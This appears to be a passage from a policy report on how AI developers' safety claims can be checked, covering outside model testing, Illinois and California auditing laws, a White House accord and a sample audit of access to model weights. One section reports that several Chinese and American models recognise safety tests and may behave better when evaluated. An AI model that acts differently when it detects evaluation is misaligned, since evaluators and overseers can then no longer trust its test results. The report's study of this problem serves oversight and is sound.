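CAISI isn't neutral. The announcement of its DeepSeek results quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, anyone, including Chinese researchers, can run their own tests and challenge CAISI's findings. They can't repeat its safeguard tests exactly, though, because CAISI keeps those questions private.

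### Checking what developers claim

Outside tests are most useful when a developer has made a specific claim. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that weren't public, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came largely from which tests each side used, so DeepSeek's individual scores may all have been accurate.

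That claim was about capability, but CAISI often has no safety claim to check. Z.ai, for example, published no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent. Western developers publish many safety claims, but not the weights that outsiders would need to check them independently.

Outsiders can still test the public versions of Western models. CAISI found that the American models in its comparison answered far fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2. This supports the developers' general claim that their safeguards block such requests, but it doesn't verify any particular score in a system card. For the strongest models, safeguards also hide the capabilities outsiders most want to measure, such as GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills.

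Political neutrality is easier to test. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own evaluation of even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026). Outside researchers found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic ones, according to the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Both findings can be true, because a model may treat some political subjects fairly and others unfairly. To refute Anthropic's score, someone would have to repeat its evaluation and get a different result.

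### What no outside test can show

Questioning a model reveals nothing about how well the developer protects its weights, because a stolen copy gives the same answers as the original. Theft no longer matters for a model that anyone can download, but the same company may have a stronger, unreleased model for which it still does.

Outsiders also can't test models they can't access, including any that a Chinese developer uses only internally. No amount of questioning ChatGPT would have warned them about the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

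Outsiders also cannot discover which tests a developer skipped or concealed. If they find that a model helps with sensitive biology, the developer may never have tested for it, or may have known and released the model anyway. A good result is just as ambiguous, because a model can refuse dangerous requests even if its developer never ran the tests it promised.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. When Ozerov made models answer only yes or no, they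 were much more likely to reason about which answer the tester expected.

Open weights make it a little easier to tell whether a model has recognised a test, because outsiders can read all the reasoning it writes before it answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and its good behaviour then looks the same as that of a model that is always safe.

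## Could independent auditors verify compliance in either system?

Auditors can read internal records and question staff, so they could learn some things that can't be learned by testing a model, such as whether the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Illinois is the first American state to make large AI developers hire an auditor, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

### What an audit needs

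An auditor needs a fixed rule or number to judge the company by, and access to the evidence, including evidence the company would prefer to keep private. She must be independent, so that she doesn't lose money or her next job for reporting a bad result. Finally, somebody has to publish her conclusion so that the public can learn what she found.

A system card is public, but the people who write it work for the developer, whose evidence they can see in full. An outsider who reviews the card is independent but can't see the records behind it. External evaluators come closer to an independent audit, though they mostly test the model and don't check whether the company followed its own framework. The standard for compliance is also often weak, since many frameworks only list what a company "may consider".

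A Chinese provider's assessment report uses a much firmer criterion, because the national standard sets numerical pass marks. But the provider can write the report itself, and only the authorities read it. The officials who then review the service are independent of the company and have access to the model. However, they don't publish their own criterion or their findings, so outsiders learn only that the service passed.

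### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the law largely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that its main addition is an annual audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the audit requirement to the one in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online content.

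Under the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material the audit reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

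The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main section, explain any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and the kind of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

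The developer makes the redactions to the report and, as in California, has to describe them. It can also bind the auditor to confidentiality, so an auditor who thinks it removed too much may not be free to object publicly. The developer can make the redactions the law permits even if the attorney general asks to see the report.

A bigger problem is that the developer writes the framework it has to follow, as it does under SB 53, so a company that promised very little could easily pass the audit. An auditor at OpenAI in 2026 could have reported the missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra, but only because OpenAI had promised to assign them.

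A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or skips the audit, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for such large companies, but the report might still matter a great deal because it could give the attorney general an independent list of breaches to start from. In the Hugging Face case, California had to demand documents from OpenAI and then complained about what it received.

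### California's auditors and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an auditor that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

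The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls meet state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

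Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited but has no register of auditors. A developer could choose a firm registered in California for its Illinois audit, since California will supervise auditors even though it won't require frontier developers to be audited.

The White House accord of 29 September also calls for outside checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page, signed by six companies, with four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor and a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording that allows the outside assessor to be an "auditor or evaluator". OpenAI might therefore argue that the tests it already arranges with outside firms are enough.

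Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and has no government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet to develop standards, and the outside assessors report to the board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials have since met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor.

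| Measure | Who appoints and pays the auditor | What the public sees | What follows a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The state can sue over the breach | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Any company that wants an assessment | The criteria for auditors, with no duty to publish results | Nothing automatic | Law in force from January 2027, criteria due by 2028 |
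| California AB 1405 | The company that wants an audit | The register of auditors; the report goes to the company | Nothing automatic for the company | Register due by 2029 |
| White House accord | Each company, since the government appoints nobody | No duty to publish | The board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem | Signed in September 2026 |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice things that an annual visitor would miss, such as the employees' warning about monitoring that OpenAI's executives set aside. But people who work beside a team every day may become reluctant to criticise it. The promise would be worth much more if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's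 approval and the company couldn't dismiss them for doing so.

### When the client pays

In all these schemes, the company either pays its own auditor or is free to. Financial auditing has long worked this way, and the best-known example of the risk is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, so it could have lost a major client by issuing a harsh report.

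Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies listed on American stock markets still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor, and the law bars the auditor from selling the company many other services. A public board inspects the auditing firms. The Illinois law has a similar rule against auditors with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explicitly stop an auditor from also selling the developer consulting, and it creates no body to inspect audits. California's register could provide some of that oversight.

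*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For about half of 473 factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others remeasure some of the results. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

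The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure than compliance with a safety framework. But Illinois could copy the arrangement fairly cheaply. It already plans to charge large developers fees to fund the law's administration, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Legislators would have to amend the law, which currently has the developer hire the auditor.

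### Who tests Chinese services?

Chinese providers can already pay outside firms to test their services. One such firm, Chaitin, advertises its tests in *AIGC Security Assessment Services*. It offers to use automated tools to ask a model large batches of forbidden questions, and to attack the model with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past its safeguards). It also offers to look for weaknesses in the computer systems around the model and advise the client on repairs.

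This can make a service safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. The client is the company that needs to pass, and Chaitin doesn't advertise that it publishes the results. The specialised agencies that reportedly help companies through the ideological test also work for the companies that need to pass.

The CAC may also use outside testers, as some of Bit Wise's sources said in 2024. Two of the state bodies that helped draft the national standard, the computer emergency team and the Ministry of Public Security's research institute, probably have the expertise to do this, but that doesn't show they test models for filings. A tester hired by the CAC would be more independent of the provider than Chaitin is, but the public wouldn't see its results, because the CAC doesn't publish test results from individual filings.

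China could set up a real audit more easily than Illinois in one respect, because the criterion already exists. An auditor could pick 50 filed chatbots at random, write new questions for all 31 risks, mark the unfiltered answers and publish how many chatbots reached 90%. The auditor would also need to be free to embarrass the CAC, because if most of the 50 failed, the public would reasonably ask why officials had approved them. An auditor whose licence or funding depended on the CAC might avoid running such a test, and outsiders would still have to trust the regulator.

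### Auditing one promise

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that only staff with written approval can copy the weights of an unreleased model. The Illinois law requires frameworks to cover the security of such weights against insiders and outsiders, so an auditor there could check this promise.

An auditor would begin by finding every copy of the model's weights, including backups and copies on rented servers. The company's own list isn't enough, because forgotten copies are the most likely to have weak protection. The auditor would then list every account that can read the files and compare that list with the written approvals and staff records. The list should include administrators who could give themselves access and software accounts that belong to no particular person. Anthropic has written that only a "relatively small number" of its employees could steal a model, and an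 auditor could establish the actual number.

The auditor next turns to the logs that record who opened or moved the files. If she checks 60 random entries and all are authorised, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all entries are unauthorised (0.95⁶⁰ is just under 0.05). If she checks 300 and all are authorised, the limit falls to about 1%.

Sampling is good enough for spotting sloppy habits, but a thief only needs to copy the weights once. If a log of 10,000 entries contains a single theft, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. To check this promise, the auditor should have software compare the whole log with the list of approvals. She should also check that the people with access can't edit the log.

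Finally, she could test the controls directly. An employee without approval could try to open the files, and a security tester could try to send a harmless file of the same size out of the company to see whether an alarm goes off. The auditor should choose the dates herself and keep them secret so the company can't prepare, just as pollution inspectors shouldn't always visit factories by day.

The auditor could publish a short result, such as "We checked all accounts with access on 12 unannounced dates. Four lacked written approval, one of them for nine days. We found no copying from these accounts. The company has closed them." She should also list anything she couldn't inspect, such as a cloud company's own records. None of this would help a thief much, and the developer could withhold server locations, staff names, the security products it uses and any weakness it hasn't yet repaired.

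This audit wouldn't show whether the promise was strict enough. If the company had approved 2,000 people, any of them could copy the weights without breaking the rule. Publishing the number of approved people, or at least a range, would let outsiders judge how strict the promise was.

### Cost, expertise and false assurance

Supervising auditors costs public money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the register. But California will charge auditors a registration fee, and Illinois will recover its costs from large developers. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost a covered company less than 1% of its annual revenue.

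Developers may find it harder to spare their safety staff's time than the money for an audit, especially if several states demand different audits. California's agency has to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

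A shortage of auditors is a more serious objection. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) complains that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Illinois lawmakers considered this problem before passing the bill. One of them, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits (My Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

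Both sides are partly right, because the work varies. An accounting firm could check access lists and approvals now, since it does similar work on companies' financial systems. Few people can judge whether a test drew out all the information a model can provide about pathogens, and most of them work for developers, governments or the handful of existing evaluators. The Illinois law lets an auditor hire such experts by contract, which makes the shortage easier to manage but doesn't increase the number of experts.

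The November report on California's law by Ziosi and others at the Carnegie Endowment also treats verification as something the state still has to build. They write that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but that waiting may leave society exposed. They see disclosure combined with government checks as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. They say California has to decide early which companies to cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and which incident reports to deal with first. The level of detail matters most for auditors, who can't test a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

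They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. If development sped up that much, an annual audit might describe models the developer had already replaced. Auditors could check some controls continuously, such as access to model weights, and return whenever a developer trained a much more capable model.

A clean audit could also make people feel safer than they should. The auditor may confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even though the model recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. Rost argues that oversight also depends on someone having the power to demand a justification from the company and impose consequences once the information is out. He rates the American medical device regulator highly on this because it can demand evidence before a product is sold and withdraw its approval afterwards, powers that an Illinois auditor does not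 have.

An auditor's report can reduce the danger of false assurance if it separates compliance from safety and lists what the auditor couldn't test. California's SB 813 takes a similar precaution by requiring the state to announce that its criteria for auditors don't endorse any AI system. A company sued over harm its AI caused can cite its audit, but the court doesn't have to treat the audit as conclusive.
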